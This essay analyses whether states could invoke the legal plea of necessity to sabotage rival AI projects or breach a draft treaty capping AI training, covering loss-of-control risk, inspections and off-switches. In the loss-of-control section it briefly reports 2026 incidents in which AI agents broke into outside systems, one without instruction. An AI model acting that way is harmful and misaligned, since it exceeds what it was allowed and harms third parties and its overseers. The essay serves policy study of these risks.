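The manual's experts could not agree on whether necessity might excuse the use of force. Some thought that only self-defence or Security Council authorization could justify it. Others worried that a state might then have no lawful way to respond to a serious cyber operation. The first view fits better with the UN Charter's limits on force, so the plea probably covers only sabotage that does not amount to a use of force.

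Several governments have said that necessity applies to cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, published by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects statements from eight of them:

| State | Position on necessity in cyberspace |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic (2024) | Applies in exceptional cases, if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril |
| France (2019) | Does not rule it out, but measures must stay peaceful and not seriously harm a vital interest of the other state |
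| Germany (2021) | May allow active counter-operations where self-defence and countermeasures are unavailable |
| Japan (2021) | Applies if the state meets the requirements of Article 25 |
| Netherlands (2019) | May justify offensive cyber operations if the damage is imminent and objectively verifiable |
| Norway (2021) | May justify disrupting a hostile operation that runs through a third country's computers |
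| Sweden (2022) | Applies, but "only rarely" |
| Switzerland (2021) | May apply as a narrowly defined exception |

Neither the United States nor China appears in the collection. Britain told the International Law Commission in 1998 that the plea of necessity "would be open to very serious abuse" (Lahmann 2023, *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*). As of 2017, Schaller knew of no state that had invoked necessity over a cyber incident, so the statements show what governments are willing to say more than what they do.

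The statements also mostly concern a state that wants to stop an ongoing attack or failure. The Dutch government gives the examples of an internet that is almost entirely inaccessible and severe shocks to financial markets, and Norway refers to an operation already under way. A rival that trains a model on its own computers has not interfered with anyone else's. Rule 26 is worded broadly enough to include other dangers, but a state that used it against a research project would be stretching it well beyond the cases that governments have discussed.

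### If the danger is a rival's domination

Suppose a state believes its rival is months away from superintelligence and secretly disables the rival's largest training run for half a year without damaging any equipment. On most views this breaches the rival's sovereignty, but it is probably not a use of force. The state pleads that it acted to avoid subjugation.

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project can easily name an essential interest, since independence qualifies. It could not rely on a wish to keep up with the rival, for the same reason that a state racing to develop AI could not rely on a wish for superiority.

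Proving a grave and imminent peril is much harder. The state would have to prove the same four steps as a racing state, beginning with the rival winning the race and ending with the rival using its lead against others. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no government could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so every powerful state will see a rival's superintelligence project as an imminent threat. They may be right about how governments will feel, but a court needs evidence of the danger, and distrust is not evidence of what the rival intends.

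The evidence would also be hard to collect. MIRI notes that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance. Progress is gradual, so a rival can keep taking small steps without ever taking one that obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing a clearer line where a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human involvement. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to react.

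A state that acts early cannot prove the peril, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late to stop the project. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* tries to solve this problem for cyber operations by treating a peril as imminent when the last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass. Arimatsu and Schmitt see support for this in the dam case, because the court accepted that a distant harm can be imminent if it is certain. Schaller objects that the standard is easy to abuse and may not reflect customary law.

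Both have a point, but the standard helps the saboteur less than it appears to. A closing window is a reason to act now only if the state has already established the danger. In Arimatsu and Schmitt's example, the state has reliable intelligence of a hostile operation. A state that knows only that its rival's models are improving quickly has no comparable evidence.

The state must also have had no other way to protect itself. It could have strengthened its defences, offered to accept mutual limits or competed lawfully. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China might expect to stay close behind the United States and so never face a decisive American lead. China's shortage of chips makes this less certain, but an American lawyer would still raise the argument. Delaney also doubts that superintelligence could easily overcome nuclear deterrence.

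Sabotage might not work well enough either. Arimatsu and Schmitt think a state need not be certain of success but must have more than some prospect of it, and should act as a reasonable state would. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month interruption would leave the rival's systems handling tasks about a third as long as they otherwise would have (2^(6/3.6) is about 3.2). Six months later, the rival could reach the capability that the sabotage had delayed, and the state would have to strike again. In the war games that MIRI's critique describes, the two sides sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on. A delay could still be enough if the state used it to negotiate, but the state would then have to explain why it had not negotiated first.

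The saboteur has one good argument about harm to the target. If superiority is not an essential interest, a rival that loses its bid for superiority has not lost an essential interest. But the same project may also serve the rival's defence and economy. Arimatsu and Schmitt read the condition against seriously impairing another state's essential interests literally. They would not weigh the two states' interests once the harm is serious, and they would resolve doubts against the acting state. A saboteur that could not tell whether a data centre served only the dangerous project would therefore take a serious legal risk as well as a practical one.

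The rules on sovereignty and intervention do not expressly exclude necessity, and Norway's position assumes that the plea can excuse a breach of sovereignty. A bigger problem is that a state that helped drive the race has contributed to the danger, and the governments most able to sabotage a superintelligence project are mostly those running one. The United States and China would probably both fail on this version of the plea.

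### If the danger is loss of control

The state might instead disable the same training run because it believes the rival will lose control of the system. The interest at stake is then at least as weighty, and all states share it. Article 25 also protects the interests of the international community, which must include human survival.

A state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI has fewer steps to prove than one that fears domination. It must show that the system will become powerful enough to be dangerous, that its developers will lose control of it, and that the result will be catastrophic. It need not show that the rival is hostile or would win a war. If each step is given an illustrative probability of 80%, the three together have a probability of 51%, compared with 41% for the four steps to domination. Neither figure amounts to certainty, but the rival's good intentions would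 not reduce the first.

Some evidence also supports it. Hendrycks and colleagues call losing control "highly likely and the default" if people hand AI research over to AI at full speed. Britain's AI Security Institute has given similar warnings. EJIL: Talk! lists several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, which makes software tools for AI developers. In September, it emerged that another agent had hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to.

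These incidents show that developers can lose control of what their systems do, but not that a particular project will end in catastrophe. None of them caused a catastrophe. The state also could not clearly establish the peril without knowing whether the rival's safeguards were adequate. That may be even harder to observe than the rival's progress, because satellite images can show a data centre but not the quality of the safety research inside it.

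A project could therefore be far too dangerous to run without being dangerous enough to excuse sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of catastrophe from the first atomic test at three in a million. By that standard, a government that knowingly ran a 5% risk of human extinction would be extremely reckless. But the dam case required a distant peril to be far more certain than 5%. The duty of due diligence fits this situation better because it takes the severity of the harm into account.

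Of the conditions for necessity, the availability of lawful alternatives changes the most. Catching up with the rival does not prevent it from losing control of its AI, and better defences may not help for long against a superintelligence that escapes. Some of the lawful options that defeat the first plea therefore do not defeat this one.

But cooperation becomes more promising, because the rival is in danger too. A government that would never give up a decisive lead to please its enemy might still stop a project it believed would kill its own people. The endangered state would have to share its evidence, propose a joint pause and perhaps ask other countries to pressure the rival. Lahmann argues that a state facing a cyber emergency should normally notify the country where the threat originates, unless there are strong signs that this would be useless or make matters worse. The argument should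 be stronger here, because a convincing warning could end the danger.

The state would also have to stop its own dangerous work. If it disabled the rival's project but continued a similar one, it would not have protected anyone from loss of control, and a judge would suspect that its aim was to win. The state would also have to avoid making the danger worse, since interference that damaged the rival's safety measures could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

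The sabotage is supposed to save the target's own people too, so it is less plausible that losing the project impairs the interests that matter most to them. This is a strong argument if the condition allows a judge to weigh the interests against each other. On Arimatsu and Schmitt's stricter reading, the plea would still fail if the operation also shut down hospitals or the electricity supply.

A country outside the AI race could plead necessity without having contributed to the danger. It might need help to carry out the sabotage, and Arimatsu and Schmitt consider it unsettled whether one state may help another that is acting out of necessity. That question matters less when the danger is loss of control over AI, because the helper would be in danger too and could plead necessity itself. If the helper were a leading AI power, its part in the race could still count against it.

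The two versions compare as follows:

| Condition | Rival's domination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Independence qualifies, but keeping up with the rival does not | Human survival qualifies, and belongs to everyone |
| Grave and imminent peril | Requires evidence of a decisive lead and hostile intentions | Requires no hostile intentions, but evidence that the rival's safeguards will fail |
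| Only way | Lawful racing, better defences and negotiation all count against the plea | Racing does not help, but a rival that is also in danger has more reason to cooperate |
| No serious harm to others' essential interests | The target may lose a project that it needs for its defence | The target's people benefit too, but damage to vital services could still defeat the plea |
| No exclusion by the obligation | Not excluded for sabotage below the level of force | The same |
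| No contribution | Fails for the leading AI powers | Open to countries outside the race |

The necessity plea is clearly stronger when the sabotage is meant to prevent loss of control over AI, mainly because the saboteur is not harming another state solely for its own benefit. On the evidence available in December 2026, the plea would probably still fail, because nobody can yet show that a particular project is about to escape control and governments have hardly begun to negotiate about the risk.

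### The risk of escalation

Under either version of the plea, the target might still retaliate. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that the United States treats every use of force as an armed attack, whereas the International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses. If China sabotaged an American project and the damage amounted to force, the United States would claim a right to respond with force. It might sincerely believe that it was under attack, even if China sincerely believed that necessity made the sabotage lawful.

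Delaney's rough personal estimate is that if Chinese sabotage delayed American AI by at least six months, the United States would back down about 60% of the time. The other 40% includes cases in which it continues developing AI with better defences and cases in which the two nuclear powers go to war.

The risk of nuclear war counts under Article 25 because such a war would gravely harm the international community. Rehman and colleagues worry especially about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the AI race creates this danger with or without their proposal, which they think would reduce it by making threats more predictable. They may be right about the cause, but a court would still have to judge the act of sabotage, and a state that chose to attack could not escape responsibility by arguing that the situation was already tense.

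A state can reduce the risk by limiting what it does. If several measures are about equally likely to succeed, Arimatsu and Schmitt would allow only the one that does least harm to other states, so a missile strike could never be necessary where a temporary interruption would work. Lahmann recommends that states prepare emergency plans that escalate gradually from less to more intrusive measures, and would give the benefit of the doubt to a state that openly followed such a plan. The deterrence proposal also favours gradual escalation, but it starts with spying on the rival, while Lahmann's plans start with the state's own defences.

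Schaller goes further, proposing that states agree on procedures for cyber emergencies, modelled on the 1969 treaty on oil spills. That treaty provides for consultation, notification, compensation and dispute settlement. A similar arrangement for AI would at least ensure that a government was warned about its dangerous project before another state sabotaged it.

### Secret sabotage and changing norms

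Hendrycks and Khoja could still be right that norms will change, and customary law could change with them. But sabotage is a poor way to change the law because governments usually deny it. Kurosaki recalls the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case that a breach does not weaken a customary rule if the state denies the conduct. The breach could weaken the rule only if the state claimed to be acting lawfully. If states disabled each other's AI projects for ten years and admitted nothing, the rules on sovereignty and intervention could remain unchanged.

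A state that keeps its sabotage secret also cannot plead necessity, because the plea requires it to admit what it did and prove that it had to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence, by contrast, does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage a rival.

A government that openly adopted a policy of sabotage could not use necessity to justify it. Necessity excuses a temporary breach in an emergency that already exists, but the policy would be a standing threat against projects that nobody has started.

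Consent would be a much firmer legal basis than necessity. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the possibility of a "joint off-switch" that would let several states shut down dangerous projects together. If governments set one up by treaty, a state that used it as agreed would break no obligation, so it would not need to plead necessity.

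## Breaking an agreement to limit advanced AI

A state that joined an agreement to limit AI and then resumed training would be in breach, so it would need a lawful way out of the agreement or an excuse for breaking it. It would plead necessity last, because the other options are easier to use when they apply. The plea would matter most if a country outside the agreement were racing to build advanced AI, since the members would then have no breach to respond to.

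### What a draft agreement would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that many. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

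An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision.

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* had already proposed a cap in 2023. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the newer draft as a way to avert military conflict over superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version in July, acknowledging that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers similar terms as an illustration and acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law". Government lawyers would rewrite much of it, but the terms are specific enough to test.

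*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how such an agreement should end. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when training could safely expand. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

### Withdrawal and North Korea's example

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. The United States never ratified it, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treats its rules on ending treaties as largely customary international law. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

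MIRI's draft would let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The wording comes from arms control treaties, including Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, saying it hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states.

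A state that withdraws to protect its "supreme interests" decides for itself whether they are in jeopardy, even though the term may sound more demanding than the "essential interest" in Article 25. It does not have to prove that the peril is imminent or that it has no other way to protect itself. But it does have to give notice and keep complying until the notice period ends.

North Korea showed how a state can get around a treaty's notice period for withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice (Finke mistakenly gives six). North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, blaming American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that only one day of the 1993 notice remained. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal,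 and the United States regards North Korea as still in violation. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, despite the announced withdrawal.

MIRI's draft makes withdrawal much harder. A member must give 12 months' notice and help ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues say that this goes beyond any precedent they could readily find. A state that followed these rules would leave the agreement with almost none of the hardware it needed to race to build advanced AI.

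### If another party is cheating

Suppose the United States discovers that China has secretly trained a model with ten times the permitted computation, and a defector supplies the training records. The United States immediately resumes its own training above the cap.

Withdrawal would be lawful but far too slow. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, China's systems could complete tasks about ten times as long after a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). A secret project would probably advance more slowly than that, but the United States would also be giving up its chips.

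Suspending obligations in response to a material breach is a much better option. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, and the training cap is plainly such a provision. When a treaty has many members, one of them can suspend its own obligations if another's breach radically changes every member's position. This rule was written with disarmament treaties in mind, and it suits an AI limit equally well because a state that stops training while its main rival continues may be worse off than if it had never joined.

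The convention requires a state to notify the other parties before suspending the agreement and normally to give them at least three months to object. The period can be shorter in cases of special urgency, and a secret superintelligence project would surely qualify. China could also use its seat on the Executive Council to block an official finding that it had cheated, but the United States could still rely on Article 60 because the draft does not require such a finding for suspension under general law.

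Governments have used this kind of argument before. The United States left a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of not complying.

The doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances would not help the United States. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, and parties that write inspectors and penalties into a treaty have clearly foreseen cheating.

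The United States could try to justify exceeding the cap as a countermeasure, but the rules on countermeasures make this difficult. A countermeasure must aim to make China comply again, and it excuses a breach only towards China. The United States owes the duty not to exceed the cap to all the other members too, so Brazil, for example, could still complain. A state should also, as far as possible, choose measures it can reverse, and developing a powerful new model is hard to reverse.

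If China violates the agreement, necessity adds almost nothing to the United States' legal position. If the United States has validly suspended its own duty in response, it has not committed a breach and needs no excuse. If the violation is too minor to justify suspension, such as a late report on a shipment of chips, it is also too minor to create a grave peril.

### If a state outside the agreement is racing

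Suppose every member has complied, but a country that never signed buys enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. The United States wants to resume training to stay ahead of that country.

The withdrawal clause fits these facts well, since an outsider's sudden progress is an extraordinary event related to the agreement, but the waiting period is again a difficulty. Finke proposes four months' notice with this case in mind, because the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. A member that gave notice when the outsider started building could leave at about the time the outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

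A member cannot suspend the agreement for material breach, because no member has broken it and the outsider never accepted it. Nor can a member justify breaking the agreement as a countermeasure against the outsider. Even if the outsider had broken some other obligation, such as its duty to prevent cross-border harm, a countermeasure against it could not excuse breaking a promise to the members that have complied.

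Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely case for Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. The argument has two weaknesses. Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and MIRI's draft denies AI chips to states that do not join and allows members to act against them, so its parties could hardly claim that they had not foreseen an outsider racing to overtake them. The change must also radically transform what a state still has to do under the treaty, and an outsider would make keeping the cap more dangerous without changing the duty to keep it.

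The dam case supports the same conclusion. Hungary argued that political change and new environmental knowledge had fundamentally altered the circumstances. The ICJ rejected this argument, partly because the treaty let the two countries adapt the project. A court would probably reject the same argument about an AI agreement that lets its members raise the cap.

Necessity is therefore the only excuse for resuming development at once, so this is the case in which the defense matters. The United States would also have a stronger claim than a state that had been racing to develop AI, because several years of restraint would help it answer the charge that it had contributed to the emergency.

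Imminence would be harder to prove. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China both halted, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A data centre under construction is therefore weak evidence of imminent peril, though it would become stronger evidence as the outsider approached the frontier.

The United States would also have many lawful alternatives. The members could agree to raise the cap or approve a larger run for safety work. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body can change the cap immediately for up to 30 days if inaction would pose a security risk, though the United States or China could veto the change. Members can impose sanctions, and as a last resort the draft authorises sabotage.

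Pressure from the members might be enough. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, argues that a government that understood the danger would not want to race, and that a government that didn't understand it would hesitate to defy an alliance of the great powers. It concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it believed superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing it wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. The United States would have to show that such pressure had failed, or that there was no time to try it.

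Suppose sanctions have failed, the outsider is a few months from a dangerous system, and China vetoes any change to the cap. The United States trains one model above the cap, uses it only to find and repair weaknesses in power grids and hospitals, and shares the repairs with the other members. It admits Chinese inspectors throughout. A plea of necessity could succeed if the United States had good evidence that existing models could not do this work.

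A plea of necessity for resuming the race to superintelligence would be much weaker, because the other members have done nothing wrong. They gave up their own projects relying on the agreement and would be exposed to two races instead of one.

### If a state only suspects cheating

Suppose China notices unusual electricity use at an American industrial site and learns that several well-known AI researchers have moved nearby. It suspects a secret training run and resumes its own training.

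China could give notice of withdrawal on suspicion alone, since it decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy. It would still have to wait 12 months and give up its chips.

To suspend the agreement, China would need an actual breach. Hungary declared the dam treaty terminated partly because Czechoslovakia planned to divert the Danube, but the ICJ held that Hungary had acted too soon because the diversion had not yet begun. If China suspended the agreement and the American site turned out to be an aluminium smelter, China itself would have broken the agreement. Countermeasures carry the same risk, since the International Law Commission (ILC) says that a state takes them at its own peril if it is wrong about the breach. China also could not suspend the agreement by claiming a fundamental change of circumstances, because an unconfirmed suspicion is not one.

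A plea of necessity would fail on the evidence, as Hungary's did. Invented figures can illustrate how misleading warning signs can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 states open to the same suspicion as China are cheating, and that the signs appear in 80% of the cheating states and 10% of the honest ones. The signs would then appear in 40 cheating states and 95 honest ones, so the chance that a state showing them is cheating would be only 40 in 135, or about 30%.

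The agreement would also give China a way to find out more. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would have to acknowledge China's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council approved a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site), the United States would have to grant access within 24 hours. If the whole process took a week, the length of task that a secret project's systems could complete would grow by only about 5% at METR's rate, so China could hardly claim that it had no time to use this process.

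A serious weakness of the inspection procedure is that the council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would be evidence of cheating, but not proof, because an honest government might also want to protect military secrets. If 90% of cheating states and 30% of honest ones would veto an inspection, a veto would raise the estimated probability of cheating in the example from 30% to about 56%. It would also remove one of China's lawful alternatives, which would strengthen a plea of necessity.

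But better evidence would usually help China suspend the agreement before it needed to plead necessity. Proof of an illegal training run is proof of a material breach, and China could suspend the agreement on that ground without meeting the other conditions for necessity. Even proof that the United States was only preparing such a run might be enough, since the draft also forbids members to "seek to develop" superintelligence.

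| Exit | Another party is cheating | An outsider is racing | A state only suspects cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | Available, but slow and costs the state its chips | The same | The same |
| Suspension for material breach | Available, and the best exit | Unavailable, because no member has broken the agreement | Unavailable without proof |
| Fundamental change of circumstances | Fails, because the treaty foresees cheating | Probably fails, because the treaty foresees outsiders | Fails |
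| Countermeasures | Possible, but only against the cheater | Unavailable | Unlawful if the suspicion is wrong |
| Necessity | Adds almost nothing | The only excuse for resuming at once, but hard to prove | Fails without better evidence |

### Whether the agreement itself excludes necessity

Even in the outsider case, a court might reject the plea without looking at the evidence. Article 25(2)(a) bars the plea if the broken obligation excludes necessity. A treaty does this implicitly if its purpose shows that the parties meant the obligation to hold in an emergency.

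The laws of war are the standard example of rules that exclude the necessity defense, and the International Committee of the Red Cross reads them this way. The International Law Commission takes a similar view of rules designed for times when the state bound by them is in danger. If that state could plead the danger as an excuse, the rules would fail in the situation they were written for.

There is a good case that an AI limit works the same way. Governments would sign it because they feared that mutual suspicion would drive them to build something deadly. The agreement is therefore meant to hold even when a member fears falling behind. If that fear could excuse training above the cap, every member would worry that the others were about to use the excuse, and the agreement would give them little reassurance.

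The details of MIRI's draft support this reading. A member whose supreme interests are threatened can already withdraw, but only after 12 months and without the AI chips. A plea of necessity would let it skip the wait and keep the chips. The draft also lists what members may do when someone is building superintelligence, including sanctions and sabotage but not a competing project. Members must normally give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, but the draft has an explicit emergency exception that lets them move the chips first and report afterwards. It has no comparable exception to the training cap for members.

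On the other side, a lawyer would point out that the draft never mentions necessity. States rarely give up a general defence by silence, and a court might want clearer wording before telling a government that it must accept destruction. A withdrawal clause also lets a state leave the agreement permanently, whereas necessity excuses temporary noncompliance by a state that wants to stay in it.

The agreement's purpose, to prevent superintelligence from killing everyone, can also support the plea. If someone outside the agreement had already lost control of a dangerous system, and the members needed a model larger than the cap allows to contain it, enforcing the cap would defeat that purpose.

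In one of the Argentine cases, the CMS tribunal considered whether a treaty that protects investors in hard times excludes a plea of necessity based on an economic crisis. It thought that the treaty would prevail in a severe crisis, but might not if the economy or society was in danger of breaking down. A court could reach a similar compromise by holding that an AI agreement excludes necessity for the dangers it was designed to manage, such as suspected cheating or a rival's steady progress, but not for a catastrophe that its procedures cannot handle.

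That seems the best reading of MIRI's draft. It would rule out most attempts to justify a return to racing, but a member could still plead necessity for emergency work to contain an escaped system, or for breaching a lesser duty. For example, a member that filed a report late because a cyberattack had disabled its ministries would not threaten the agreement's purpose.

### What a successful plea would leave in place

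Even if the United States persuaded a court that necessity excused one training run above the cap, the agreement would still be in force, as the dam treaty would have been if Hungary's plea had succeeded.

Under Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that pleads necessity must comply with its obligation again "if and to the extent that" the emergency no longer exists. The duty can therefore return in stages. If the members disabled the outsider's main data centre but a smaller one survived, the United States might still be entitled to run its defensive model, but no longer to train a bigger one.

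The duty to comply revives once the necessity ends, but this is difficult to apply to a model that already exists. When Britain stopped bombing the *Torrey Canyon*, the emergency measure was over, but an AI model remains useful long after its training ends. MIRI's draft caps training runs, so once the duty revived, the United States could not start another run above the cap. It also could not train the existing model much further, because the draft limits such additional training to 10^23 FLOP. But the cap itself would not clearly require the United States to delete the model.

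Under the law of reparation, a state that commits a wrongful act must restore the earlier situation as far as possible, which could mean deleting the model and every copy. But if a plea of necessity succeeds, there is no wrongful act to repair, so this duty does not apply. The United States could then emerge from the emergency with the most capable model in the world and a legal argument for keeping it. Even if it deleted the model, its researchers would remember how they had built it.

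The other members could reply that necessity excuses only what the emergency requires, so each new use of the model would need its own justification if it broke the agreement. Using the model to speed up AI research, for example, would probably violate the draft's separate restrictions on research. They could also argue that keeping such a model ready for use breaches the duty not to advance towards superintelligence. Both arguments are reasonable, but a treaty should settle the point explicitly.

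Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had openly released many of these older models, so MIRI's draft lets people go on using them and restricts only further training. A state that asked for the same treatment for an emergency model would have a weak case, because a government can lock up or delete a model it has kept to itself, while nobody can recall one that is already on thousands of computers.

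Article 27 also leaves open whether the state must pay compensation for "any material loss". The ILC expects the states concerned to negotiate this, and thinks compensation can stop a state from shifting the cost of its protection onto an innocent one. Hungary accepted that it would owe Czechoslovakia compensation even if its plea succeeded. After Argentina's crisis, the CMS tribunal thought Argentina would have had to pay even with a valid plea, but the LG&E tribunal did not.

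After an emergency training run, other members could claim compensation for costs such as extra inspections or new cyber defences. Their greatest loss would probably be their position relative to the state with the better model, and it is doubtful that this counts as a material loss. Money could not restore that position, but sharing the model's defensive benefits or placing the model under joint control would come closer to doing so.

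### How drafting could narrow or widen the plea

The simplest way to narrow the plea is to exclude it expressly. A clause might provide that no member may invoke necessity to justify training above the cap, and Article 25(2)(a) would then bar the plea. But a government facing a real catastrophe would probably break the agreement anyway, and would then have no legal reason to limit what it did or to stop afterwards. Some governments might also refuse to join an agreement with such a clause.

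A treaty limiting advanced AI could handle emergencies better with a clause covering them than without one. The clause might allow a training run larger than the treaty otherwise permits, for a fixed period and a purpose the other members had approved, with their inspectors present. It should also specify what happens to the model at the end, for instance that the state must delete it or hand it to the agreement's technical body. The treaty could then exclude the necessity defense for everything else, and a state that refused to use the emergency procedure would find it hard to claim that it had no alternative.

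Notice periods affect the plea less obviously. A long notice period discourages withdrawal, but it also lengthens the time in which a frightened state cannot lawfully leave and may turn to necessity. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks a rival's systems can complete would just over double during Finke's four-month notice period, compared with a tenfold increase over twelve months. A short period reduces the incentive to plead necessity but makes it easier to leave and race.

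Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That would protect the agreement from opportunistic exits. But if such an outsider later appeared, necessity might be the only argument a threatened member had left. A fixed term with regular reviews would reduce this risk, because members could expect a chance to change the rules. Any withdrawal clause should also require a state that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it gives notice again, to prevent a repeat of North Korea's one-day argument.

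Stronger inspections would make necessity harder to plead, because a state that suspected a violation could seek an inspection instead of resuming training. Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in MIRI's draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. The draft instead requires consensus to start one. Adopting the convention's rule, and denying a vote to the state under suspicion, would prevent the United States or China from blocking inspections of its own sites.

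A duty to consult would also help. MIRI's draft sets deadlines for answering a complaint, but a member that plans to exceed the cap in an emergency should have to warn the others first, present its evidence and give them a few days to offer an alternative. Consulting would give the state a much better record to show a court, and a state that skipped these steps would need a very good explanation.

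Some ways of drafting the treaty would make the necessity plea largely irrelevant. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A state whose chips had stopped working could not resume training, however good its legal excuse. But the same switches could also disable a model that a member needed in an emergency against an outsider, so the treaty would have to specify who could keep the chips running, and for how long.
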